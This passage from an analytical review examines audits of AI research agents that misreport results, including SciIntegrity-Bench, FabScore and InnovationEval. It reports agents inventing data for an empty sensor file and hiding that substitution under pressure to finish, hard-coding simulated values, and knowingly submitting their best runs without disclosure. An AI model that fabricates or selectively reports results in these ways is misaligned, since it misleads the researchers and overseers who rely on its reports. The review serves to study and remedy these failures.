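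Hardly anyone has tried the repair. Meng and colleagues did not try it on AutoResearchClaw. Miyai and colleagues changed their writing agent's instructions and information at the same time, so the effects of the two changes can't be separated.

If careless reporting is the cause, the errors should be real values placed under labels that are easy to confuse with the right ones, and they should make the agent's method look worse about as often as better. Alfaqeeh and colleagues do not report how many of the 47 misplaced numbers they found made the agent's own method look better, although someone could count them from the labels they released.

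To show that an agent knowingly misreported a result, an auditor needs a transcript in which the agent notes the correct value, or the failed run, before writing something else. The same benchmark's public files include full transcripts for some agents, so auditors can check those.

| Case | Evidence | Best-supported cause | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong numbers in four of seven AI Scientist papers | One sentence of description | None | All four causes remain possible |
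| MLR-Agent's results after failed runs | Logs show a failure, then simulated values | Invention, in the code | Whether the writing model knew |
| Jr. AI Scientist's extra ablations | No plan, code or run; a reviewer had asked for them | Invention, in the text | How far better information would prevent it |
| BiCA's 85.5% success rate | A preset rate of 0.85 in the script | Invention, in the code | Whether a person or an AI wrote it |
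| FARS's 10-point difference | Files give 2.2 points and no source for 10 | None | Invention or an unsaved calculation |
| AI Scientist-v2's scores from other search phases | The same error in four papers | Pipeline fault | Whether the model preferred better scores |
| AutoResearchClaw's method sections | The writing model never sees the program | Pipeline fault, then invention | How many cases missing files explain |
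| 47 misplaced numbers in *Into the Unknown* | Real values under other labels | Careless reporting | Chance matches and deliberate choices |
| InnovationEval's best runs | Transcripts show awareness | Knowing misreporting | Why the agents did it |

Causes can also combine. In AutoResearchClaw, a pipeline fault probably led the writing model to invent content, so giving it the program might help, and so might letting it leave the section blank.

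### Tasks that cannot be finished honestly

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested pressure to finish as a possible cause of invention. Each of its 33 research tasks contains a trap. In one, the agent must rank machines for maintenance using a sensor data file that has column headings but no readings. Seven language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, attempted every task, for a total of 231 runs.

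The team graded the runs by hand with a checklist for each task. They gave 36 runs (15.6%) a "fail" for misconduct. About 43 more were "flawed", meaning the agent committed no misconduct but its work was unsound, incomplete or poorly done. Together, the two groups make up the 34.2% in the paper's abstract, so the team found no misconduct in more than half of the runs behind that figure. The flawed group apparently includes agents that openly said they had simulated missing data.

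Because every task was a trap, these rates do not measure how often agents misreport ordinary research. Yang and colleagues state that admitting failure is the only correct response to all 33 tasks, but their checklists are more lenient. In one task, the agent has to pick four of twenty benchmarks, and it can finish the work and pass if it chooses reasonably or discusses how representative its choice is. Nineteen of the 36 failures came from three of the eleven trap types, in which the agent lacked data, a required tool or part of a laboratory procedure. No agent failed in the 42 runs with traps for peeking at test data or leaving out unfavorable measures.

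Given an empty sensor file, Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, named four machines that appear nowhere in the file, and gave an average bearing temperature of 62.3°C and a maintenance schedule. It had generated the data with a script that, according to Yang and colleagues, looked like an ordinary preparation step. An auditor who compared the report with the script's output would probably have found matching numbers.

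The prompt in these runs forbade the agent to stop "due to errors, missing data, or uncertainty", although the software had a command for quitting unsolvable tasks. To measure the effect of this pressure, the team ran each of the three missing-data tasks three more times per model with the pressure and three times without it, for 63 runs in each condition. Agents made up data in 36 runs with the pressure and 35 without it, but they hid the substitution in 13 runs with the pressure and only two without it. Six of the seven models hid it at least once under pressure, compared with two without it.

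The effect on disclosure is large, but it comes mostly from one task, the empty sensor file, which accounted for ten of the thirteen hidden cases. The team also counted three partial disclosures as disclosures. If these count as hidden, the number of hidden cases without pressure rises from two to five.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models have a built-in bias toward completing tasks that changing the prompt cannot remove. That may be true, but both versions of the task required a substantive report, so the agent was still under some pressure to deliver one. In a better test, the prompt would state that a one-page explanation of why the analysis is impossible counts as a finished report.

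The paper's abstract says that all seven models generated synthetic data when data was missing, but an appendix records none in GPT-5.2's eighteen repeated runs. No model generated synthetic data under pressure in one of the three tasks, which came with a week of real measurements. The authors graded the runs themselves and did not measure how often two graders agreed.

*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) covers more models but does not audit finished papers. It tests 18 models on 36 tasks at five levels of institutional pressure. At the highest level, scores ranged from 55.8 to 71.6, which the study equates with one mistake in every three decisions that matter for integrity. Larger models and reasoning models did not reliably do better.

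### Why hard-coded results nearly vanished

Simulated or hard-coded values were the most common type of experiment mismatch in FabScore, but *Into the Unknown* found hard-coded results in only two of 135 submissions. The two audits counted different things and covered different tasks and models.

The two papers count differently, which explains part of the gap. When a simulated experiment fills a large table, FabScore counts dozens of mismatches, but the judge in *Into the Unknown* would record one failed criterion, or a few. FabScore attributed about 520 claims to simulated or hard-coded values, and its papers average 48 claims, so eleven average papers containing only such values would be enough to produce that total. Eleven papers are 8% of the sample. The real share is probably higher, because few papers consist entirely of simulated results. Still, the difference between 8% and 1.5%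 is much smaller than the difference between a third of all mismatches and 1% of verdicts.

The categories also differ. *Into the Unknown* has separate criteria for hard-coded values and for claims about which experiments the agent ran. An agent that simulated an experiment and reported it as real might fail only the second criterion, which agents failed in about a quarter of cases.

Differences between the tasks probably also matter. Besides having ample time and computing power, the agents in *Into the Unknown* worked in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry. Experiments in these fields are often simulations, so the agents had less reason to replace a dataset they could not obtain. The SciIntegrity-Bench results fit this explanation, since failures there were most common when the agent lacked something it needed.

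The evidence that better models reduce these failures is mixed. FARS, the newest system in FabScore's sample, had very few mismatches, but its model is unknown. The models in SciIntegrity-Bench are newer than most of those behind FabScore's papers, and they still made up data in more than half of the missing-data runs. *Into the Unknown* reports that GPT-6 Astra never failed the criteria that compare paper and code, while six of the nine agents failed them 56% to 84% of the time. Yet hard-coded results were rare among all the agents. If better models were the main reason they were rare, the weaker agents should have produced more of them, but there were only two cases, too few to show a trend.

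So the tasks and counting rules are the more likely explanations, but nobody has tested either. Running FabScore on the *Into the Unknown* submissions, whose files are public, would remove the difference in definitions. Giving the same agents a task with a missing dataset would show whether they still invent results when they cannot get real ones.

### Signs that an agent knew

The clearest evidence of knowing misreporting comes from InnovationEval, which Owen (2026) describes in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by the research institute Epoch AI. According to Alfaqeeh and colleagues' summary, agents did many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show that they were aware of it. This selection was outside the task's scope, and without it little of the claimed improvement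 remained. Checking such a paper against its logs would not reveal the problem, because the best run did get the reported score.

No agent in SciIntegrity-Bench fell for the traps about unfavorable measures, but its tasks were different. Agents there had to make a recommendation, such as whether to launch a new recommender system, from a set of good and bad measures. InnovationEval's agents were choosing among their own runs to show an improvement, which is closer to what research agents normally do.

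Yang and colleagues also describe agents that recognized a flaw and then suppressed it, but the evidence of concealment is thin. In one task, a retailer sets its advertising budget as a fixed share of the previous month's sales, so sales and advertising affect each other. Gemini asked in a code comment whether it could use a statistical method meant for such cases, then used a simpler one and claimed a return of about 1,099%. In another task, Kimi noticed a sudden jump in measurements of flame speed. It explained the jump as a change between "two distinct combustion regimes" and never considered a measurement error. Both agents had the information they needed, but Gemini's comment was only a question and Kimi included the jump in its findings, so poor judgment explains both cases equally well.

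Kirgis and colleagues' study of agents working on the research questions of two unpublished conference papers offers only a little evidence on misreporting. The agents had several automated tools review their drafts. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited it in their final reports. They had also received the harsher reviews, but this does not show intent to mislead. One human reviewer said that the results seemed to come from "post hoc choices". The team lists five recurring failures, which involve judgment, planning and following instructions, and none is a misreported number.

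An agent can also contradict its own data without apparent intent to deceive. Eulig asked agents to find a method for distinguishing muons from electrons by when their light reached a simulated detector in ice. In 7 of 28 attempts, the method gave the reported result, but the agent explained it wrongly or claimed that the method worked more widely than it had tested.

In the most instructive attempt, Eulig deliberately gave the agent a false claim, that electrons produce a larger share of early light. The agent checked the claim against its simulations and rejected it, as did the four other agents given the same instructions. The agent in this attempt then chose the spread of arrival times as its main measure because, it said, a muon's path alone spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. But its own table gave a total spread of only 6.73 nanoseconds at the shortest distance.

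The correct value was in the agent's files, and the same agent had produced both the table and the explanation, so a missing file or a faulty handover cannot have caused the error. General dishonesty is also unlikely, because the agent had just corrected a false statement in its instructions. It probably checked its explanation less carefully than it had checked Eulig's claim.

Eulig gave five agents the right measure and the physics behind it, and none of them gave a faulty explanation. Three of the five agents without this help did. This resembles the repair test for pipelines, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in six, and the agents could have copied the explanation from their instructions.

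### The dispute over "fabrication"

There is a case for calling every mismatch a fabrication, as FabScore does. A false number misleads readers who rely on it, whatever its cause, and "fabrication" is accurate for a simulated value presented as a measurement. A milder term such as "misattributed" can also mislead, because it can cover an invented number that happens to match something in the files.

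Alfaqeeh and colleagues object to the remedy and the level of distrust that the word implies, and they also compare agents' errors with those of human researchers. In psychology, the program statcheck recalculated about 250,000 reported p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. About half of the papers contained at least one inconsistency, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe such errors as mostly inadvertent. The comparison is loose, because statcheck looks for contradictions within a paper and doesn't use the underlying data.

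Studies also use the word "fabrication" too differently for their results to be compared. In Yang and colleagues' checklists, choosing only easy benchmarks without comment "counts as fabrication", and so does treating a correlation as a cause. Eulig uses "fabricate" for explanations that contradict an agent's own data. MLR-Bench's 80%, FabScore's 21.2% and SciIntegrity-Bench's 20.6% (the share of pressured runs with hidden synthetic data) measure three different things.

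Alfaqeeh and colleagues use "fabrication" in two ways. They first define it by what the files show, as a number that no experiment produced. Later they treat it as a question of intent that calls for sanctions, whereas misattribution calls for better record-keeping. But the files do not reliably show whether an agent was honest. A model can fill a gap with a plausible number without any sign that it is aware of doing so, while InnovationEval's agents knowingly presented a selection of real numbers. It would be clearer to report what the files show, such as "no source found" or "value from another run", and to make claims about intent only when a transcript supports them.

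### Choosing a remedy

A fix for one cause may not address another. If an agent invents results because it cannot run an experiment, it needs an acceptable way to report failure. The SciIntegrity-Bench experiment suggests that removing the pressure to finish will make agents more open about synthetic data but won't stop them from using it. Disclosure would still help because a pipeline could stop before writing the results section whenever the agent reports in its summary that the data was simulated.

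If the pipeline passes on the wrong file, the developers have to fix the connection and then rerun the pipeline to see whether the error disappears.

To prevent misplaced numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting values into the paper directly from the result files instead of retyping them. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found, but did not test it. Automatic insertion prevents typing errors, but it will still insert the baseline's score if the agent points to the wrong entry. Many agents in their benchmark already inserted calculated values automatically, so comparing the error rates of inserted and retyped numbers would be a simple first test.

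Improving the link between a paper and its files is less likely to stop an agent from knowingly picking its best run, because the paper already matches the files. A system can instead report how many runs it made and score the chosen version again on fresh data, which corrects for luck whether or not the agent knew it was selecting the best run.
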